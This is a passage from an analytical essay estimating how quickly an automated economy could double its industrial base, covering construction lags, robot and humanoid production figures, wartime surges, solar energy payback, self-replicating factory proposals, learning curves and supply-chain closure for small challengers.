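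These results assume that new equipment works as soon as somebody pays for it. They also assume that consumption is frozen and plants run day and night, so the share of output that goes into investment passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. Binder doubts that people in any real economy would tolerate this. If the country saves at most half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If it saves at most 30 per cent and the lag is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

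Raising the savings rate above 50% barely shortens the first doubling. With a six-month lag, no savings rate brings it below 4.1 years, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. An incumbent that recognized the race late could therefore not make up much time by rationing consumption.

Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would not help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of them, and Binder lets the planner demolish some and reuse the components. This saves a few months at most, even if nearly everything survives the move. People are still using most of the equipment, and a block of flats contains little that a machine-tool factory needs.

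### Where the model could be too optimistic

Long construction lags would cause the most delay. With no limit on saving, the first doubling takes 2.4 years without lags and 5.6 years with a one-year lag. Binder does not consider longer lags, but if a second year added as much as the first, an average lag of two years would mean the first doubling took nearly nine years.

Energy projects already take that long. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, new power plants typically take several years, high-voltage lines seven to ten years or more, and large transformers two to four years to arrive. Permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits account for much of the wait for power lines. A government in a race could suspend them, but that would not produce more transformers. The model has no separate transformer industry, so it would not capture a transformer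 shortage.

Advanced chips might cause similar trouble. One reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggests that chips might hold growth back by the fourth doubling if not the first, because money may not be enough to scale up a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder is sceptical because chips make up a small part of the capital that growth requires, but he concedes that he has not studied the matter in detail. Their share of capital is weak evidence either way, since a shortage of even a cheap part can stop a factory.

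Two other simplifications also affect the estimate. The model starts with a mature automated economy, which makes the estimate too short because investors would need time to react and the first robot builders would still be learning. It also starts from today's mix of industries, which probably makes the estimate too long because that mix is likely to shift towards automation before machines can do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, and think it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A tenfold rise is hard to reconcile with Binder's results unless production methods also improve a great deal, since running existing plants around the clock would only roughly double their output.

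### How fast robot production grows today

Real production figures provide a check on the model's early years. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate robot output and ask how quickly ordinary managers and workers could increase it.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
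| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The growth figure for humanoid robots is the most striking but the least informative. Growing from hundreds of robots to thousands is easy, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, which customers buy for inspection and security.

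Humanoid production has kept up most of its pace in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and projects more than 50,000 for the full year, which would mean a doubling time of about seven months since 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports other first-half counts ranging from 19,100 to more than 30,000. The total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, but Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the latest growth to robots that serve the public in parks and shops, and robots in those jobs do not expand industry.

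The world's stock of industrial robots is growing far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts it at 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. At that rate it would double in about eight years.

### Wartime production

A surge in demand could change these trends. Denain and Rivière compare yearly output growth before and after several military emergencies. The last column shows their wartime figures as doubling times.

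| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
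| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the cases considered most comparable, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar jump would shorten the doubling time of production to 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms and drones.

Tank output doubled this fast because governments took over car factories, steel and workers that already existed. The American economy as a whole grew far more slowly, so these doublings do not show that an industrial base can double in six months. They are better evidence of how fast a country can redirect its industry, and they suggest that a large incumbent could multiply its weapons well before it multiplied its factories. Even redirection has limits, as synthetic rubber production started from almost nothing and took four years to become a full industry, despite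 huge government spending.

### Factories and gears

The first delay is building new factories. Denain and Rivière find that a robot factory could open in 6 to 9 months in China if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 months is more common. Most Western countries need two years or more, but they can save time by converting old plants. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to make electric vehicles.

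The number of factories needed is a smaller obstacle. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

Among the components, only precision reducers are close to being a constraint. A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and a humanoid typically needs 20 to 40. Planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints such as hips, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six, which caps production at 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry buys any planetary reducers. That cap is about 30 times the output of 2025 and about ten times the output projected for 2026. If output doubles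 every seven months, humanoid makers would reach the cap in about two years.

The cap should rise, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under a demand shock. Robots with dexterous hands would use up some of that gain, since each could need three or more times as many reducers.

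Considering both factories and reducers, they think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 without assuming such a surge.

If production followed the faster path and doubled once more in 2031, factories would have built roughly 12 to 22 million humanoids in the four years after the surge. Binder's model has just over 20 million robots at that point, which is near the optimistic end of what Denain and Rivière's figures allow. Those figures leave out any help from robots in building robots. The comparison covers only robots, so it doesn't support the model's doubling of the energy supply, which would be much harder.

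### What the start-up phase does to a race

A challenger that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries can skip the slow first doublings. In Binder's model, with plants running day and night, an ordinary economy takes 4.9 years to reach eight times its original energy output. An economy that began with the fastest-growing mix would take 2.9 years, two years less. If plants run as they do now, the difference is nearly four years.

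Starting with the right mix could matter as much as a faster doubling time. Suppose the incumbent is ten times larger and both sides have the same maximum growth rate, but only the challenger starts with the right mix. After 4.9 years, the challenger has grown 32-fold and the incumbent eightfold, so the incumbent is only 2.5 times larger. If the challenger also has a shorter doubling time of six months, it overtakes the incumbent in less than 2.4 years, compared with 3.3 years if both had started at full speed.

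Building speed adds to the difference. In Binder's model, a country that saves half its output doubles its energy supply in 4.3 years with a six-month lag and in 5.8 years with a one-year lag. Those lags roughly match buildings that take one year and two years to finish, so building at Chinese rather than Western speed might shorten the doubling time by about a year and a half. The reduction would be smaller if machines arrived faster than buildings went up.

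A small challenger would not necessarily have these advantages. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations in its metal and machinery industry, which a fast-growing economy would need most, rose by 44 per cent. Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports that total installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* calculates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and finds that even American-made arms rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials.

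If China were the incumbent, the start-up phase would therefore widen its lead over a Western challenger. The challenger would first have to build the machine-tool and component industries that China already has, while China used its own to build more.

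## How short could doubling times become with better designs?

A fully automated economy could probably double in four to eight months if its owners redesigned production around robots, even without new technology. Getting well below four months would take machines nobody has built yet. The best-studied example is a solar power system, designed to be light and short-lived, that might reproduce itself within weeks. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and no comparable estimate exists for them.

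The earlier figure of about a year assumes that factories keep their present methods but replace workers with robots and computers. Binder considers the figure conservative because engineers designed those methods around human workers and their wages. The third part of his study examines how fast the economy could grow if engineers chose new methods for a world where labour is nearly free and equipment is the scarce resource.

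### Better methods without new technology

Binder starts from an economy that runs its plants at the emergency level and builds as fast as the fastest projects on record, with no time lost to permits. With today's methods, that economy would grow at a rate of 0.68 a year and double in just over a year.

The best-supported improvement is to cut spending on things that only human workers need. For a mining company, these include lunches, offices, a payroll department and truck cabs. Offices account for the largest savings. Without these costs, the growth rate rises to 0.88 per year, a doubling time of nine and a half months. Some of the cuts are guesses, since an automated firm would still need part of the legal and accounting work that firms buy today, but Binder has more confidence in this change than in any other.

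On Binder's estimates, running every plant like the best ones would bring only a modest gain, well short of the two- to fourfold improvement that Davidson and Hadshar allow for better management. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could supply everywhere, such as good management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes that half of the gain only saves labour, which would already be cheap.

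Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could matter more. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one does the same work for $50 but lasts only five. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the share that wears out each year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the durable machine costs about $8 a year and the flimsy one $12.50, so a firm today would buy the durable one. In an economy that grows at a rate of 0.7, and so doubles about every year, money spent on a machine could have earned 70 per cent a year elsewhere. The durable machine then costs about $73 a year and the flimsy one $45. Such an economy would grow about a billionfold over the durable machine's 30-year life, so most of those years would add almost nothing to the machine's value at purchase.

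Firms would also use more labour. In Binder's model, robots and computers do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of today's wage, so firms can often save money by adding robot workers and doing without some of the specialised machinery they bought to save on human labour. In his central case, half of all industries need less than half as much other equipment to produce the same output. This is a long extrapolation, because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, not to a 92 per cent fall.

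There is historical evidence that production can work with less equipment. The growth rate implied by American input-output tables, assuming free labour, has more than halved since the first tables in 1947. Over those decades, steelmakers and other manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which increased output per worker but also the capital used per tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery.

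Binder's model can therefore use production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough across the years to compare. An industry that adopts an old method must also take its other inputs from that year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter uses 1972 construction and legal services. Robots and computers always come from 2017. The model mostly uses the oldest tables for heavy materials and the 1987 table for machinery.

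| Methods of production | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 0.68 | 12.2 |
| Today's methods, without costs that serve only human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, with better management, short-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
| Older methods for goods that are easy to compare, without costs that serve only human workers | 1.12 | 7.4 |
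| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The slow end of that range has much better support than the fast end. The 7.4-month figure relies on goods that statisticians can count in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, whereas the figures of 4.5 to 4.9 months also rely on comparisons of dollar values across decades. In both rows that include short-lived equipment, the shorter doubling time depends on limits to how cheaply firms could build each kind of equipment. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied those limits as engineering estimates without supporting measurements.

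Even if two sides had the same technology, a challenger that redesigned its industry might double its industrial base twice as fast as an incumbent that only automated its existing plants, and that difference could decide the race.

### Why construction lags matter more as growth speeds up

Better machines run into the construction lag. Suppose an economy consists of machines that build copies of themselves and never wear out. Let K be the number of machines, k the output per unit of capital (the number of new machines each one builds in a year) and τ the lag, in years, before a new machine starts work. The machines that enter service today are the ones that the smaller stock of τ years ago produced:

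dK/dt = k × K(t − τ)

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, then τ years ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). Substituting this and dividing both sides by K gives

**g = k × e^(−gτ)**

The growth rate appears on both sides because the same lag reduces growth by a larger factor when growth is faster. When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the exponential is close to 1 and g is close to k. When the lag is long, g increases only about as fast as the logarithm of k. The table gives solutions for machines of increasing productivity.

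| Doubling time with no lag (months) | With a one-month lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

In the third row of the six-month column, the lag is as long as the doubling time. The economy doubles while each new machine is waiting to start, so machines must be twice as productive as they would need to be without the lag. Halving the doubling time to three months requires machines four times as productive as these, and halving it again to six weeks would require a further eightfold improvement. At that stage, shortening the lag is far more useful than raising productivity. With the machines in the bottom row, cutting the lag from six months to one reduces the doubling time from 3.0 months to 1.3.

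Chemistry partly limits how short the lags could become. Concrete needs time to set, furnace linings have to cure, and a silicon wafer takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced chip factory. Binder counts only the time the work takes and leaves out queues. Large power transformers, for example, take about three months to fabricate, although customers wait years for them. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its transformer factories, but too optimistic for one still starting up. Even his shortest lags reduce the growth rate of an economy without costs for human workers from 1.15 to 0.88.

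### How fast could the energy supply double?

All production uses energy, so an economy cannot keep growing faster than it can multiply its power supply. The energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy that it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the electricity went into making more panels, and everything else were free, the number of panels could grow by only a tenth per day. In general,

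**growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time**

With a payback time of ten days, the doubling time is at least 0.693 × 10, or about a week.

Today's solar power is far from that. In the fourth part of his study, Binder calculates that in an automated economy running on ordinary solar farms, the farms would take 1.57 years to generate the energy needed to replace them, including the energy used throughout their supply chain. This limits growth to 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole would grow at 0.48 a year and double in 17 months, compared with about seven months for a similar economy that burned fossil fuels. Neither doubling time includes construction lags. The estimate of four to eight months therefore applies to an economy that still runs on fossil fuels, and a side that wanted to sustain that pace would need a better source of energy.

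To shorten doubling times, Binder designs a solar power system that does as little as possible besides reproduce quickly. He chooses solar because fossil fuels run out and nuclear plants take a long time to build. More efficient smelting would not help much, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. The large savings come from using less material, which becomes possible if each part has to last only one year instead of 25.

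The resulting panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, generate the electricity. Perovskite is a crystalline material that absorbs light well. Each square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

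Most of the energy needed to build a solar power system goes into parts other than the panels. A complete system has to collect the current, raise its voltage, store enough energy for the night and carry the electricity to the factories. For factories 1,000 kilometres away, Binder calculates an energy payback time of 10.4 days, with almost two-thirds of the embodied energy in cables, converters and transmission lines. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste almost half of the electricity, but the ore takes hardly any energy to produce.

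This figure still leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels and cables. A factory that runs for decades spreads that energy over a large output, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are young. If the economy grows at a steady rate g, the average age of its equipment is 1/g, so at a growth rate of 0.1 per day the average machine has worked for only ten days.

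Binder handles this with a breakeven time for each process, which is how long a plant must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy it took to build the plant. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, takes 2.6 terajoules to build. In a year it makes about 810 tonnes of aluminium, which embody 62 terajoules, so it breaks even after about 16 days. If process i adds T_i days to the payback time directly and has a breakeven time of b_i days, then its full contribution is T_i × (1 + g × b_i). Adding up all the processes gives

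payback time = T + gS

where T is the sum of the direct contributions and S is the sum of T_i × b_i. Since growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the fastest possible rate satisfies

g × (T + gS) = 1

For the 1,000-kilometre system, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. Solving the quadratic gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days when Binder includes the time to process materials and build the factories. His other designs, which vary the distance and leave out storage, give between 9 and 23 days. If every shipment between factories also took up to twelve days, the limit would stay between about ten days and a month.

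The conclusion that energy could double within weeks doesn't depend on Binder's lightweight factories. With as much equipment as industry uses today, the doubling time for the 1,000-kilometre system increases from 13 days to 32, before lags. The components are less certain. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, above the 25 per cent he assumes, but manufacturers don't yet make them at scale. The battery's catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. The panels would also exhaust known caesium reserves before the system reached 100 terawatts, five to six times present world energy use, so engineers would need panels without caesium.

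These limits apply only to the energy sector, not to how fast robots or chips could double. In an economy that runs on fossil fuels, the slowest single sector would allow a growth rate of 9 per year, but the whole economy grows at only 1.15 per year because its industries depend on one another. If energy were free but other industries kept their present methods, the growth rate would rise only to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months.

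Binder suspects that vehicles, robots and chips could hold growth back more than energy would. A wafer, for example, spends 90 days in the factory, and an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow about 50-fold in that time. Chipmakers would therefore have to start about 50 times as many wafers as the economy needed that day. If they cut the time to 30 days, as Binder thinks an automated industry could, they would still have to start between three and four times as many.

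### Early designs for self-replicating factories

Engineers have been proposing self-replicating factories for decades, also with doubling times measured in months. In a 1980 NASA summer study, reported in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would use local materials to expand and build more factories. The team set a design target of one year for the factory to copy itself, but had no working machine to base this on.

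The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* described a lunar plant that would copy itself in 90 days, with each copy needing about four tons of specialised parts from Earth. Six further doublings, in under two years, would raise the amount of material launched from 4,700 tons a year to 300,000.

In 1995 Lackner and Wendt proposed a colony of specialised robots in a desert on Earth. The robots, 10 to 30 centimetres in size, would dig up soil, extract metals and silicon from it in electric ovens, and make solar cells and more robots. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the population would double every three to six months.

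These figures are close to Binder's range of four to eight months but give it little independent support, because nobody built any of the machines.

### Smaller machines, animals and molecular manufacturing

Making everything smaller might shorten the doubling time. A robot arm a tenth the size can move its hand at the same speed over a tenth of the distance, so it finishes each movement in a tenth of the time. Its products are a thousand times lighter, but if small arms are building more small arms, their number doubles sooner. Once there are enough small machines, they can build full-sized ones.

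*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* applies this reasoning to an ordinary machine shop that weighs 6,250 kilograms and fills 125 cubic metres. Shrunk fivefold in each direction, with a robot in place of the machinist, the shop would weigh 50 kilograms and fill one cubic metre. The author estimates that a full-sized shop with human workers would take about a year to reproduce itself, and the small automated one, running day and night, about five weeks. The author calls the analysis crude and concedes that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way. A machine shop also leaves out most of an industrial base, including mines, smelters and chip factories.

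Freitas and Merkle looked for a similar pattern in nature. They compared the mass and replication time of 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them proposals, and fitted the formula

replication time in seconds = 1.78 × 10^7 × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4)

By this rule, a replicator has to be 16 times lighter to reproduce twice as fast. The rule fits artificial designs much less well than it fits the broad trend across living things. It predicts ten years for a 100-tonne factory, where the NASA team aimed for one, and about 14 months for a 20-kilogram desert robot, where Lackner and Wendt's design implies less than five. It predicts under 15 years for a proposed 443-ton space probe that would take 54 years to copy itself. The designers mostly assumed their replication times, so the comparison is weaker evidence about factories than about animals.

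Some complex animals can multiply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies develop from egg to adult in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a population could double roughly every day. Rats are closer to the strength and intelligence that industrial work might require, and their populations can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from these examples that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

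This comparison could be too cautious, because evolution did not select for the fastest possible machine. It could also be too generous, because a rat eats fats and proteins that plants have already made from air and water, while an industrial base has to start with rock. Freitas and Merkle similarly note that replication time depends on how much a machine must make from raw materials. Their example is a simple LEGO replicator that copies itself remarkably quickly for its size. Some algae grow on sunlight, air and water and still double in a couple of hours, but as Binder notes, they can't generate electricity or hold up a building.

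The most extreme proposal is molecular manufacturing, in which machines smaller than a cell would build objects by placing individual molecules. Freitas and Merkle suggest that such machines might copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, and say a millionfold expansion would then take about two and a half days. But a millionfold expansion is about twenty doublings, which would take less than six hours at 1,000 seconds each, about a tenth of their figure. If one side built such machines first, either growth rate would make the rest of the race irrelevant.

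Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and the energy limit would apply to it too. To double every 1,000 seconds on sunlight, the machines would need panels that generated as much energy in 24 minutes as it took to make them. Binder's film would need almost nine hours, even if every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to produce. Much thinner panels might take less time. But a molecular factory that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need the same masses of battery and cable as any other factory, and Binder expects it to double in weeks. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out an energy supply that doubled in several days.

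### Learning curves

Even without a breakthrough, production usually gets cheaper with practice. A learning curve describes how much a product's cost falls each time the total amount produced doubles. If robots and factories become half as expensive to make, the same industrial base can make twice as many of them, and its growth rate doubles. Such growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last.

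Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs. The figure is about 3 for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware, and 2 to 10 for energy and agriculture. It is 0.2 for computer chips, which they treat as an outlier. The one estimate they found for robots, a single doubling, comes from an investment firm that doesn't publish its data. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

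Suppose the growth rate doubles after every n doublings and the first doubling takes D years. The first n doublings take nD years, the next n take half as long, and so on:

total time = nD × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = **2nD**

The sum converges even though the number of doublings is unlimited. If D is one year and n is 3, the economy would become infinitely large after six years. This is impossible, so some physical limit must stop the process first. A construction lag alone changes the result. The table compares the ideal case with one in which machines become cheaper at the same pace but still take six months to come into use.

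| Size of the economy | Years to reach it, no lag | Next doubling (months) | Years to reach it, six-month lag | Next doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 15.7 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 6 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 512 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 5.6 | 0.75 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

With a fixed lag, doubling times shorten too slowly for their sum to converge, so the economy never reaches infinite size. Growth still accelerates, but for doublings to take weeks, learning has to shorten construction times as well as reduce costs.

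The Earth's energy supply sets another limit. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use at most 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet, enough for 100 trillion humanoids. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they made the calculation, which leaves room for about 30 doublings. On their middle assumption, robots would double every few hours by the time they reached the limit.

That starting point is too favourable for an entire industrial base. Steel, power plants and buildings are not new products, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and the limit of 5 per cent of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts, so there is room for only nine doublings. If the growth rate doubles once every three doublings, an economy that starts out doubling every year would be doubling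 every six weeks when it reached that limit. By then it would have grown about 500-fold, so neither side could count on such short doublings early in a race.

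## Can a small industrial base copy itself without outside supplies?

Nobody has shown that any industrial base smaller than the world economy can make everything it uses. A challenger a tenth the size of the United States is probably large enough to do so eventually, but a challenger a thousandth the size probably isn't, at least while it depends on the most advanced computer chips. An incumbent might therefore stop the smaller challenger's growth just by refusing to sell it a few parts.

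Estimates of doubling times don't show whether a small industrial base can copy itself, because size cancels out of the equations behind them. In Binder's model, an economy with $34 billion of capital grows as fast as one with $34 trillion, because the model assumes every industry can operate at any scale. The model also ignores trade, treating American industry as if it made everything it buys. But American chipmakers buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them.

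### Why a small gap matters

Closure is the share of an industrial base's parts and materials that it can make without outside supplies. Freitas and Gilbreath apply the idea to energy and information as well as matter, since a base must also power its factories and direct their work. A self-sufficient base must make enough of every kind of part. One that makes only half the motors it needs must import the rest or grow more slowly.

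Suppose a base doubles every year and imports 2 per cent of its inputs by value, all of them chips that go into new machines. It has stored a year's supply at its present rate of use when the imports stop. The stock won't last a year, because the base uses more chips every month. If g is the growth rate and S is the stock, measured in years of present use, the base will have used (e^(gT) − 1)/g years' worth after T years. Setting this equal to S gives

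**time until the stock runs out = ln(1 + gS) / g**

A stock of outside supplies that would last one year at the base's initial rate of use runs out in nine months because the base is growing, and a ten-year stock runs out in three years. After that, the base can build no more machines, however much steel and electricity it has, and it starts to shrink as old machines wear out.

The table shows how much a base with this 2 per cent gap would have to spend on chips in advance, as a share of its current annual purchases.

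| Years the stock must last | Cost if the base doubles every year | Cost if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% |
| 4 | 43% | 370% |
| 6 | 180% | 5,900% |

Stockpiling enough chips for the first year or two is cheap insurance against losing outside supplies, but stockpiling enough for a whole race is expensive. A challenger that doubled every six months and needed 3.3 years to close a tenfold gap would have to store chips worth about 1.4 times everything it now buys in a year.

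Suppliers can slow the base's growth without cutting off its supplies, by selling it the same number of chips each year. Suppose a tenth of the base's machines wear out annually. With a fixed supply of chips, the base can build only as many machines each year as it does now. Its first doubling then takes 1.6 years instead of one, its second takes another 4.1, and it never reaches eight times its original size. For exponential growth to continue, whoever supplies the missing 2 per cent must expand as fast as the base does.

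### How small can a steelworks or a chip factory be?

Many plants have a minimum efficient scale, an output below which each unit costs much more to make. Steel is one of the easier cases. A large blast furnace makes several million tonnes of iron a year, but electric furnaces that melt scrap can be economical at a few hundred thousand tonnes. The United States makes about 80 million tonnes of steel a year, so an industrial base a tenth the size of the American one would need enough steel for several big plants. At today's proportions, a base a thousandth the size would need only 80,000 tonnes. But in Binder's fastest-growing economy, metals' share of output is about eleven times what it is now, which would raise the figure to nearly 900,000 tonnes, enough for a small steelworks. The base would have little scrap to melt, though, so it would also need a way to smelt ore on that scale.

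Chips are much harder. An engineer at a Samsung chip factory, or fab, writes in *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that an advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. One fab would be less than 1 per cent of the capital in a base with a tenth of America's $34 trillion of capital, but about 30 to 75 per cent in a base with a thousandth.

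The fab also needs machines that would be even harder for a small base to make. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML sells, costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. A small base might need just one or two, but to build them itself, it would have to reproduce ASML and its specialised suppliers, which now serve the entire world.

A single oversized plant delays growth but doesn't prevent it. Let K be the base's capital and F the part of it tied up in capacity that the base is still too small to use. If wear is ignored and only the rest contributes to growth, then

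dK/dt = g × (K − F)

A base might have $34 billion of capital, of which $15 billion is idle fab capacity. If it would double every year without the idle capacity, its first doubling takes about 1.5 years and its second 1.2. Later doublings take closer to one year, and the total delay never exceeds about ten months.

But a self-sufficient base needs many such plants at once. If their idle capacity would cost more than everything the base owns, the base can't start growing on its own. Freitas and Gilbreath described the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy as unknown, and there still seems to be no estimate for one that makes its own advanced chips.

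### What the designers of seed factories assumed

According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the 100-ton figure for NASA's lunar seed factory was based largely on Apollo's carrying capacity and earlier estimates, rather than on an estimate of the minimum. Four Apollo missions could have carried roughly 100 tons to the Moon. The figure was also within the range of earlier estimates, which were 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves and 433 tons for a self-copying interstellar probe.

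Freitas and Zachary also had one engineering reason. Some of the equipment was already close to its minimum practical size. The smallest practical chemical plant for processing lunar soil weighed about 1,000 kilograms, and the design used two weighing 1,250 kilograms each. This is useful evidence about chemical plants, but it is little evidence about the rest of the factory, and they call their numbers crude estimates.

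Engineers of that period did not expect full closure at the start either. Those who studied space manufacturing concluded that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those percentages came from factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. They were also measured by weight, which is what matters when launching things to the Moon. Freitas and Merkle quote a colleague as saying that 96 per cent closure would cut the material sent from Earth by a factor of 25. On Earth, a missing 4 per cent by weight could be a much larger share by value, because chips are very light and expensive.

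Chips top the list of vitamin parts, which a self-copying factory imports instead of making, because producing them takes many tons of equipment and the factory needs only a few ounces of them. Such a small amount is also easy to store and smuggle.

Closing the last part of the gap can require processing far more raw material. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. Two to 14 kilograms of soil would provide over 90 per cent of the necessary materials. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms to obtain all of them, because some of those elements are extremely rare on the Moon. A factory designed around 18 common elements would need only 45 kilograms. These amounts don't apply on Earth, where mines work much richer deposits, but needing fewer materials would still be an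 advantage.

Parts have a similar problem, since a machine added to make one part, such as a bearing, has parts of its own, and some of those may need further machines. If each item on the list of parts the base must make adds more than one new part on average, the list never ends. If the average is below one, the list is finite but may be long. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 10,000 at an average of 0.9, and to 100,000 at 0.99.

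The best historical example of a nearly closed plant is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918. According to Freitas and Merkle, it made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, and achieved almost complete closure for car production. But the plant did not make copies of itself, and it depended on human workers and rubber from Brazil.

A base could instead start with low closure and make more of its own parts as it grows. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely, and each generation would make more of the next, until the industry needed nothing from Earth. By then it would weigh between 156 and 40,000 tonnes, a 250-fold range that shows the growth rate is very uncertain. The strategy would also suit a challenger on Earth, provided that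 nobody interrupts its imports before it can do without them.

### Would chips hold back growth?

In the comments on the first part of Binder's study, the two sides disagree about chips partly because they have different economies in mind. One reader had thought that doubling advanced chip production every year with current technology could be difficult and might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, but still expected a fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that his calculation was for an economy already arranged for rapid growth, in which the chip industry could make up for long lead times by expanding further in advance.

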